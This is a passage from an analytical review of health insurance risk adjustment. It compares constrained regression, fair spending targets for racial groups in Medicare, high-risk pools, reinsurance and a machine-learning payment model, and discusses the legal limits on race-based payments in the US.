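The data change and the constraint are more closely related than they look. Suppose the regulator added the same amount, δ, to every member's recorded spending. Refitting OLS would raise person k's payment by δâₖ, where âₖ is again the predicted chance of membership. Keeping the total fixed would then take δp from everyone, so each payment would change by

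cₖ = δ(âₖ − p)

A constraint produces this same change, with δ = e/(a − p), so it gives the same payments as adding a flat amount to every member's record. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a − p is 0.1, so only a tenth of the addition reaches the group, and closing the $2,400 gap would mean adding $24,000 to each record.

A percentage increase adds more to the records of expensive members, so it directs more money to people who have a mental illness and another major illness. These people had the largest shortfall in the Medicare data, which explains why the method did better than the constraint there. The method would do worse if a group's cheaper members had the largest shortfalls.

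Bergquist and colleagues' second test concerned care that people had not received. It compared the 60% of people in poorer neighbourhoods with the 40% in richer ones. After adjusting for age, sex and illness, spending was $162 lower in the poorer neighbourhoods. Payments based on OLS were already $127 higher than these people's actual spending. Adding a flag for poorer neighbourhoods to the model removed that surplus by making payments match past spending.

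Raising recorded spending by 10% added an average of $993 per person in the poorer neighbourhoods, but their average payment rose by only $25. The formula's adjusters barely distinguish these people from others, so most of the addition went elsewhere or disappeared when the regression held total payments fixed. The increase was also poorly targeted. Payments rose by $55 for the poorest fifth of people, who had no spending shortfall compared with the richer neighbourhoods, but fell by $2 for the middle fifth, who had the largest shortfall.

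Combining the flag with the 10% increase had a much greater effect. The average payment rose from $10,055 to $10,922 for people in poorer neighbourhoods and from $9,660 to $9,851 for people in richer ones. These averages imply that total payments rose by about 6%, so this version evidently did not hold the total fixed. Cutting everyone's payment by the same dollar amount to restore the original total would lower the averages to about $10,330 and $9,260. The combination would still move far more money to poorer neighbourhoods than the data change alone, but payments for people in richer ones would fall below their original level.

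### Two fair spending targets for Medicare

Reitsma and colleagues used constrained regression but replaced the usual target of zero net compensation with fair spending targets. They drew on a 20% random sample of traditional Medicare. Their main analysis used 2018 diagnoses to predict 2019 spending for 4,398,035 people aged 65 or over who were not on Medicaid.

The baseline formula resembled Medicare's. It used age, sex, 86 condition groups, six combinations of conditions, and whether a person had first joined Medicare because of a disability. It also included county of residence, because Medicare sets its payment benchmarks by county. Average spending was $8,345.

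For the first set of targets, the researchers fitted a separate regression to white people only. It predicted spending from age, sex, number of recorded conditions, original disability and county. They then applied it to the other groups to estimate what their members would have cost if they had used care as white people did. Each group's target was the difference between this estimate and the group's actual spending.

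The second set of targets added 5% of average spending, or $417 per person, to each group's existing net compensation. The researchers took the 5% figure from the bonus that Medicare pays to highly rated plans.

| Group | Average spending | Baseline error | Added by first target | Error under first target | Error under 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | +$300 | −$148 | −$31 |
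| Asian or Pacific Islander | $5,868 | +$1,513 | +$604 | +$2,117 | +$1,930 |
| Black | $7,734 | +$691 | +$518 | +$1,209 | +$1,108 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | +$1,088 | +$513 | +$1,601 | +$1,505 |
| White | $8,557 | −$129 | about −$68 | about −$197 | about −$183 |

The last two columns combine the published baseline errors and additions. The changes for white people are calculated from the group sizes, assuming that cuts to white people's payments fund all the additions. The researchers' policy brief, *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), gives a range of $300 to $518 for the additions, which leaves out the $604 for Asian or Pacific Islander people.

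Reitsma and colleagues met each set of targets in two ways. The first was a constrained regression, with one condition for each of the four minority groups and one that kept total payments equal to total spending. The second was post-processing, or changing the predictions after fitting the formula. They added the required amount to each minority group member's prediction and subtracted an equal amount from each white person's prediction.

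The baseline formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending. The constrained formula explained 12.6% under the first set of targets and 12.7% under the 5% targets. Post-processing left the figure at 12.7% under both sets. Results were similar for the years before and after.

As in the Dutch studies, small differences in fit can accompany large changes in payments. Here, a loss of fit of just under 0.1 percentage points can occur with a typical payment change of more than $500 per person. Bergquist and colleagues add that R-squared and net compensation are the wrong measures to use when observed spending is itself too low.

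### Paying by illness or by race

Post-processing gives every member of a group the same amount, including people with no recorded illness. Constrained regression changes the weights on risk adjusters, so two people with the same characteristics receive the same payment regardless of race. Weights rose for conditions that were more common in the minority groups than in the overall population. The median condition weight fell by $14.

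Reitsma and colleagues found that the constraint also raised average payments for people of other races in counties with more social and economic disadvantage. They consider this a strength, since poor access to care is not confined to racial minorities. Because total payments were fixed, the money had to come from other people, presumably those in better-off counties or with conditions that are less common in the targeted groups.

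The condition weights alone probably cannot explain these shifts. Half of the weights changed by between −$68 and +$30, and the average Black beneficiary had only 1.4 of the conditions, so changes of that size could not add $518 per person. The weights for a few conditions increased more, but much of the shift probably came from the county variables.

Medicare's actual formula has no county weights, so to use this method CMS would have to either change local payment rates as well or direct all the money through diagnoses and a few personal characteristics. The second option would probably reduce accuracy more, because it leaves the regression fewer ways to identify the groups.

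With post-processing, though, CMS would need to know each person's race to calculate the payment. An algorithm partly infers the race code in Medicare's research data, and according to *Hispanic-White Differences in Double Bonuses for Quality of Care in Medicare Advantage*, the code undercounts Hispanic people. Each time the code wrongly listed a Hispanic member as white, the insurer would lose $513 plus the deduction for a white person. Under a constraint, coding errors distort the group averages, but no one's payment depends on their own code.

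### What US law allows in 2026

No court appears to have ruled on either method. Post-processing is more open to legal challenge because it sets different payments for people who differ only in race. Since *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* in 1995, the Supreme Court has applied strict scrutiny to such distinctions by the federal government, which must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A flat $518 for every Black beneficiary, including those with excellent access to care, would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored.

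Constrained regression uses race only to fit the formula. That makes it easier to defend, but a challenger could still argue that the government chose the weights to raise payments for particular races. The outcome might depend on whether a court looked mainly at how the formula treats individuals or at why the government adopted it.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids organisations that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability under its Title VI regulations for disparate impact, meaning policies that harm one group more than others without intent to discriminate. HHS still prohibits intentional discrimination and will consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The Department of Justice (2025) had already amended its own Title VI regulations.

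HHS also removed a provision that had let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. That provision was the closest in the regulations to the reasoning behind racial spending targets. The rule that removed it applies to organisations such as insurers and hospitals and does not mention Medicare's payment formula, but it suggests that the present administration would not adopt either method for this purpose.

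Even before the change, Title VI offered patients limited protection because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* argues that ending agency enforcement removes a critical safeguard. The International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) reports that a separate rule against discrimination in health care, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, remains in force except for gender identity provisions that a federal court struck down.

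A regulator could avoid racial classifications by setting targets for poor neighbourhoods or people with little education, but these would be an imperfect substitute. McWilliams and colleagues found larger surpluses for Black and Hispanic individuals than for less-educated people or for communities with many Black, Hispanic or less-educated residents.

### Who decides what a group should cost?

Reitsma and colleagues present their targets as demonstrations and say that real ones would need broad consultation and more research. Bergquist and colleagues call their own 10% figure arbitrary and warn that regulators often do not know the right level of spending. Any choice of target is partly political, including the choice to accept past spending.

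Medicare has made this kind of decision before. In the early 1990s, it stopped basing doctors' fees on existing payment patterns and began using estimates of the time and effort each service should take. It raised fees for office visits relative to surgery because policymakers wanted doctors to spend more time with patients. Experts can study how long an office visit should take, but nobody can directly observe what a whole group would spend with good access to care.

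Using white people's spending as the standard assumes that they receive the right amount of care. Some of that care may be wasteful, and some white people also lack access to care. European researchers have proposed basing payments on "acceptable costs" instead, which cover only medically necessary care that providers deliver cost-effectively. This approach might lower the standard for everyone.

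A more specific weakness of the first set of targets is that the white-only regression counts a person's conditions without distinguishing between them. Diabetes counts as much as heart failure, even though heart failure adds more than twice as much to predicted spending in Medicare's own formula. In the hospital data of Obermeyer and colleagues, uncomplicated diabetes was almost three times as common among Black patients as among white patients. If minority groups in Medicare also tend to have the cheaper conditions, some of the estimated shortfall reflects their mix of illnesses rather than poor access.

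I am least convinced by the target for Asian or Pacific Islander people, which is the largest. Only 2.3% of them died during the year, compared with 4.0% of white people, though they were just one year younger on average. Part of their low spending may reflect good health that the diagnoses do not capture. McWilliams and colleagues found that people with lower spending were in worse health, but those people were Black and Hispanic.

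The first target leaves a shortfall of $148 for American Indian and Alaska Native people. By its measure, they cost more than similar white people, so part of their spending counts as excess. The shortfall would still give insurers a reason to avoid them. A regulator could prevent this by setting every target at zero or above.

If better access raised a group's spending towards the white average, the first target would shrink, but the 5% addition would continue after the gap had closed unless the regulator removed it.

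### Illnesses that doctors have not recorded

A group with poor access to doctors probably has more undiagnosed illness. Reitsma and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their estimates of the disparities too small, because the white-only regression uses the number of recorded conditions. Suppose each condition adds $3,000 to predicted spending, and doctors miss one condition for every five members of a group. The target would then be too low by an average of $600 per person.

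Unequal diagnosis also affects who benefits from the correction. In the Medicare sample, 42% of people had none of the conditions in the formula. A constraint could help the people among them who were in targeted groups only through other characteristics, such as their county. Post-processing also helps them, but the payment for someone with several undiagnosed illnesses is no higher than for a healthy member of the same group.

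Paying insurers more for recorded conditions might encourage them to find and treat undiagnosed illness, or it might only increase the extra coding described earlier. In *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment*, McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2025) suggest basing risk adjustment partly on patients' reports of their own health, which depend less on doctors' coding. Their first analysis suggests that sampling error and missing responses are manageable, though people with poor access to care may also be harder to survey.

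### Does the extra money reach patients?

The case for fair spending targets depends on insurers competing for profitable groups by giving them better care. Under its current formula, Medicare already pays insurers hundreds of dollars more for Black and Hispanic people than they cost in traditional Medicare, yet disparities in access and use persist in Medicare Advantage. Bergquist and colleagues would take this as a sign that the incentive is too weak. But insurers may instead attract these members in other ways, such as low premiums, and keep much of the surplus.

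Enrolment figures fit both explanations. Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander people are more likely than white people to join Medicare Advantage, as we would expect if insurers wanted to enrol them. But the figures don't measure whether they receive more care after joining.

The first set of targets would strengthen the incentive. At present, if insurers spent as much on their members as traditional Medicare would, their expected margin would be $820 higher on a Black member than on a white member. Post-processing would raise the difference to about $1,400. Reitsma and colleagues did not study how insurers would respond, and their data include no spending by Medicare Advantage plans. They say any reform would also need a system to ensure that the extra payments address the causes of disparities.

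Research on other Medicare payments suggests that enrollees receive part of any increase. One Medicare rule doubles quality bonuses for plans in certain counties. Hispanic enrollees are less likely than white enrollees to live in those counties, so their plans receive less. *Hispanic-White Differences in Double Bonuses* argues that this probably reduces Hispanic enrollees' benefits and raises their premiums, because plans pass on some of each change in payment. Lower premiums would save members money but would not necessarily get them an appointment with a specialist.

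Doctors' incentives matter as well. *Payments to Physician Practices* found that practices received less for visits by Black and Hispanic patients than for similar visits by white patients. The gap was 14% to 15% for children, and patients' type of insurance explained most of the difference across all ages. The gap's effect on care is uncertain. However, a higher payment to an insurer will not change a practice's incentives unless the insurer also pays the practice more.

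## What else could close the gap, and what do payers do now?

Giving a group its own risk adjuster is still the simplest way to remove the group's average prediction error. The main objection is that insurers and doctors can often influence who is recorded as belonging to the group.

### New risk adjusters and what they reward

Van Kleef and colleagues demonstrated constrained regression on two groups, users of home care and users of physiotherapy, and both groups got risk adjusters soon afterwards. *High-risk pooling for mitigating risk selection incentives in health insurance markets* describes the 2016 formula as including the previous year's spending on both types of care. By 2017 the physiotherapy adjusters were based on patients' diagnoses instead. In 2021 the home-care adjusters were still based on spending, with nine classes covering the three previous years, according to Oskam (2026),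 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets*.

The Dutch government accepted such flags reluctantly. *Risk equalization in competitive health insurance markets* (Eijkenaar, van Vliet and van Kleef, 2018) reports that the government called spending-based adjusters a second-best solution and promised to replace them when better ones became available. It judged that weaker selection incentives were worth some loss of cost control. The formula also has flags for repeated high costs, including one for people who were in the top 0.5% of spenders in each of the three previous years.

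Eijkenaar and colleagues tested the opposite flag, for people with persistently low spending. One version covered the 53% of the population who had been in the bottom 70% of spenders for three years in a row. The 2017 formula overpaid for them by an average of €208 per person, or €1.8 billion in total. Adding the flag improved the formula's fit, but substantial errors remained for groups in a health survey.

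The flag would also reward insurers for small increases in spending. The 70% threshold was about €1,081 a year. If someone usually costs €1,050 and the insurer lets this rise to €1,090 in one year, the person no longer counts as a low spender for the next three years. The insurer's payment goes up by at least €208 in each of those years, so an extra €40 of care would bring in more than €600. The flag's weight has to be larger than the average error it corrects, because the other adjusters already capture part of the difference.

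Most markers that identify healthy people have this problem or another. Van Kleef and colleagues found that the 2021 formula removed 91% of the €1,847 profit that insurers would make on each person with no condition in GP records. But an insurer was still €556 better off with someone who reported good health than with someone who did not. Survey answers and GP records cover too few people to serve as individual flags. A flag for low hospital spending would cover everybody, but an insurer would gain whenever a patient crossed the threshold of about €600. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest using these markers in constraints instead.

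Diagnosis flags reward insurers more for recording diagnoses than for spending on care. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that inflated coding costs Medicare $49 billion a year. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, attributes a smaller overpayment, $38 billion in 2024, to private plans enrolling people who cost less than predicted.

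A diagnosis flag can also be too broad. The Dutch formula of 2020 combined about 200 types of hospital diagnosis into 22 payment groups, and insurers lost an average of €3,733 per leukaemia patient even though leukaemia was in one of those groups. A separate flag for every type would have added too many variables and given unstable weights for rare diagnoses. As a compromise, Oskam, van Kleef and van Vliet (2023), in *Improving diagnosis-based cost groups in the Dutch risk equalization model*, estimated a weight for each of 209 types alongside all the other adjusters, then merged types whose weights were within about €500 of each other. They also allowed one person to belong to several of the resulting 26 groups.

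This considerably reduced the errors for individual hospital diagnoses and for people with several such diagnoses. The improvement was smaller for illnesses in GP records, presumably because many patients with those illnesses had not been to hospital, so they still had no flag.

Patients can foresee some costs that last year's data don't show. Dutch insurers used to lose €4,000 to €5,000 on each woman who was pregnant or gave birth, and women often chose more comprehensive policies for the year they expected to give birth. Since 2023 the payment formula has included a flag for pregnancy and childbirth in the current year. A constraint would have been a poor substitute, because it could have done little more than raise payments for all women of childbearing age. Oskam suggests considering current-year flags for some chronic diseases too, but warns that they would weaken insurers' incentive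 to prevent illness.

### Sharing the cost of expensive patients

Regulators can also reimburse insurers for part of patients' actual costs. In a high-risk pool, the regulator or the insurer selects the people with the largest expected losses before the year begins. At the end of the year, the pool covers some of the insurer's losses on those people, using contributions made for everyone outside the pool.

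Oskam simulated a pool containing 1% of the Dutch population, alongside the 2021 formula. A random forest used people's earlier spending and risk adjusters to select the members. The formula underpaid for them by €6,050 on average, compared with €4,918 for the 1% with the highest spending in the previous year. The pool reimbursed losses above €18,611 per member, which was just enough to bring the average shortfall in the pool to zero. It used 2.6% of total spending and required a contribution of €61 for each person outside it.

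Reinsurance with the same budget would cover all of a person's costs above €104,325. The table compares the two, using the average size of the errors for 109 chronic illnesses and for people with none of them.

| | Formula alone | With high-risk pool | With reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system fit | 35.3% | 46.7% | 60.3% |
| Average size of group errors | €182 | €107 | €139 |

Reinsurance is much better at matching payments to individual spending, but the pool does more to reduce selection incentives. Much of the reinsurance money goes to patients with very large, unpredictable bills. Regulators who introduce reinsurance also commonly refit the formula to the spending that remains, which lowers the weights on illness flags and takes back some of the money for chronically ill people. Oskam found that reinsurance worked better with a flat contribution and no refitting. McGuire,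 Schillo and van Kleef (2020), in *Very high and low residual spenders*, found that combining the two methods substantially improved overall fit in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

Two Dutch studies allow a rough comparison between pooling and constrained regression. Both used the 2016 formula and the 2012 health survey. The pooling study selected members by their survey answers and tested the results on 30% of respondents. In the table below, the constraint closes 40% of the gap for people in poor self-rated health, and its figures are calculated from the errors that Withagen-Koster and colleagues published. The second row covers people who reported no chronic condition and people who had ever had diabetes, a stroke, a heart attack or cancer.

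| | Pool of 1% | Pool of 5% | 40% constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the difference between good and poor self-rated health | 15–19% | 40% | 40% |
| Reduction in the errors for five illness-related groups | 16% on average | 43% on average | 31–60%, depending on the group |
| Share of a general rise in spending that insurers recover from the pool | 1.5% | 4.4% | none |
| Pool's cost as a share of total spending | 0.96% | 2.2% | none |

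On these averages, a moderate constraint does about as well as the larger pool without reimbursing any costs, but it overpays for many cheaper patients with an illness flag. A pool reimburses only losses, so it never increases the profit on an individual patient. It is also well suited to small groups with very large losses. In Oskam's simulation, the five illnesses with the largest significant shortfalls were all cancers, and the pool turned the largest shortfall, €3,497 per person, into a surplus of €72.

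Neither remedy helps much with ill people who have no illness flag. Nearly everyone in Oskam's pool already had one. In the survey study, insurers already received an average of €10,371 under the formula for each member of the 1% pool, about four times the average for all adults. Most ill people without a flag therefore remain outside the pool, and their insurers have to pay the contribution. For example, that study's pool hardly changed the losses on people with migraine, probably because few of them qualified for it.

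A pool and a constraint can complement each other because the pool covers a few very large losses, while the constraint corrects the average for a broad group. Van Kleef and van Vliet (2022), in *How to deal with persistently low/high spenders in health plan payment systems?*, compared three ways to use information on persistent spending. They concluded that, in terms of incentives for both selection and cost control, a pool combined with a constraint could do substantially better than the spending-based flags then in the Dutch formula. This is the best evidence that regulators can use information on past spending without rewarding extra spending.

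Letting premiums vary with the costs that the formula misses would remove the selection incentive without either remedy, but sick people would pay more. Oskam estimates that the Dutch formula alone achieves 81% of the subsidy from healthy to sick people that a single premium for everyone would achieve. The remaining 19% would become differences in premiums.

### What a more flexible model can and cannot fix

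Shenfeld and colleagues built Franklin, a machine learning model, as a possible replacement for Medicare's formula. It predicts spending from the same kinds of data (age, sex and diagnoses) but uses nearly all diagnosis codes instead of only those in the formula's 115 condition groups.

Franklin first represents each code as a list of 50 numbers, giving similar lists to codes that tend to appear in the same patients' records. It then sorts the codes into 250 clusters and scores each person by how closely their diagnoses match each cluster. Finally, a series of decision trees predicts the logarithm of spending, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. Shenfeld and colleagues used 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending for about 4.2 million people in traditional Medicare, excluding people who died.

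| | Medicare formula | Franklin |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared, logarithm of spending | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| R-squared, spending in dollars | 0.110 | 0.121 |
| Average absolute error | $7,409 | $7,223 |
| Rank correlation, everyone | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation, people in no condition group | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that Franklin is three times more accurate holds only on a logarithmic scale. The improvement is small in dollars, which are what insurers gain or lose. The logarithmic scale gives a lot of weight to differences between low-cost patients, such as one who costs $100 and one who costs $1,000, and little to the size of a very large bill. Distinguishing between low-cost patients is still useful, because insurers can profit by attracting the cheapest people among those who bring the same payment. In a rough simulation, Franklin reduced Medicare's overpayment from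 such selection by 16% to 21%.

The study offers much less evidence on average errors by group. Its main comparison of racial groups, rural residents and people with mental illness uses rank correlations and the R-squared of log spending. Franklin does better on both measures for every group, but neither measure shows whether a group's average payment is right. If the model halved every prediction for people with mental illness, their rank correlation would stay the same.

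After calibration, Franklin's average predictions were within 3% of actual spending in each tenth of the population, ranked by predicted cost. Accuracy within these tenths does not guarantee accurate averages for other groups. A model trained on the logarithm of spending also lacks the guarantee that OLS gives for flagged groups.

In principle, better prediction can remove the conflict between groups. Let x stand for everything that a model knows about a person, and suppose that its prediction f(x) equals the average spending of all people with the same x. Then for any group G that x identifies,

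average of (Y − f(x)) in G = 0

This holds for all such groups at once, including overlapping ones, so correcting the error for one group no longer creates an error for another. In the earlier example of people with heart disease, mental illness or both, a flexible model that included both diagnoses could set the right average payment for every combination.

A more flexible model does not help if the data fail to identify the group. In the example of 1,000 people, where the only adjuster is for one condition, a random forest would produce the same payments as OLS, and the unflagged group would still be underpaid by $2,400 per person. Only new information about its members could close that gap without making predictions worse for others.

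Franklin uses more information and a more flexible method than Medicare's formula, so comparing the two does not show how much each change contributes. The extra information is probably important for the 47% of people in no condition group, for whom the current formula uses little more than age and sex. But CMS leaves out many of the extra codes on purpose, for the reasons given earlier. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that Franklin may be harder to exploit because the effect of a code depends on a person's other diagnoses and can be negative, but they acknowledge that coding habits might change in response.

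If past spending was too low, a more accurate model can make matters worse. Franklin put 15.8% of Black people and 22.9% of Hispanic people in the lowest tenth of predicted spending, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the current formula. The shares in the lowest tenth of actual spending were almost the same as Franklin's, at 16.0% and 23.1%. More accurate predictions would tend to remove the surpluses that insurers now receive for these groups, which is the opposite of what fair spending targets are meant to do. Shenfeld and colleagues recognise this problem and mention post-processing as a possible response.

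### Which payers use constraints in 2026

The Netherlands appears to be the only payer that requires its regression to remove a chosen group's average error. The pharmacy constraint it adopted in 2024 sets net compensation to zero both for people with high pharmacy spending in recent years and for everyone else. In 2017 data, about 35% of people were in the high-spending group. They cost insurers an average of €4,979 each, compared with €976 for the others.

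According to Oskam, these two groups were previously the classes of a risk adjuster, so the Dutch government replaced a flag with a constraint on the same groups. This removed a perverse incentive. With the flag, one additional prescription could raise the payments an insurer received for the next three years, because the threshold for high spending was only about €170 a year in those data. Under the constraint, crossing the threshold does not change the payment for that person.

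Oskam reports that the change significantly improved payments for chronically ill people but left predictable profits and losses. The official framework for evaluating the Dutch formula now includes the average error for people with at least one of 35 chronic diseases and for people with none. Oskam would like the framework to cover individual diseases too, because an insurer can skimp on care for one disease even if payments for chronically ill people as a whole are accurate.

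CMS runs both the Medicare and Marketplace formulas, and neither appears to have a constraint on a group's average error. CMS publishes predictive ratios for many groups, including some without a flag, but uses them to check the formula. Shenfeld and colleagues state that CMS calibrates Medicare's formula so that predicted and actual spending match in each tenth of predicted risk. Plans can still be underpaid for an unflagged group within every tenth.

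Medicare does constrain the weights themselves. They have to be positive, and a severe form of a disease cannot have a lower weight than a mild one. These conditions have the form

θ(illness) ≥ 0 and θ(severe) ≥ θ(mild)

They keep the formula medically plausible and prevent insurers from losing money by recording an illness or a more serious form of it. Unlike a constraint on a group's average payment, they are not based on what any group costs, and they can even create group errors. Suppose that 100 people have a severe form of a disease that adds $4,000 to their costs, while 300 have a mild form that happens to add $4,400 in that year's data. The ordering rule gives both forms a weight of $4,300. Insurers are then overpaid by $300 for each severe case and underpaid by $100 for each mild one, although OLS would have paid the right average for each form.

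CMS does not appear to have published a reason for leaving out constraints on group errors, but researchers have given some general ones. Oskam notes that constrained regression makes a formula more complex and its results harder to interpret, and that policymakers and insurers value being able to explain each weight. An OLS weight for heart failure is easy to defend as the extra cost of heart failure. A constrained weight may be higher than that cost because many people with heart failure also belong to another, underpaid group, which is harder to explain to an insurer. Oskam expects regulators to keep OLS for the payment formula rather than adopt machine learning, because they value transparency, though they may use machine learning to design risk adjusters or select members of a pool.

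A regulator also has to decide which groups should get a constraint. The Dutch government thought its formula needed only maintenance, but insurers objected that it still underpaid for chronically ill people and others. In 2020 the government began a project to define the goal of risk equalization based on existing law. Van de Ven and colleagues report that insurers, researchers and officials failed to agree on the goal and disputed whether payments should reflect characteristics such as lifestyle, migration background, homelessness and failure to pay premiums. They agreed, however, that the system should not underpay for chronically ill people, which may have made it easier to adopt a constraint based on pharmacy spending, a broad sign of chronic illness.
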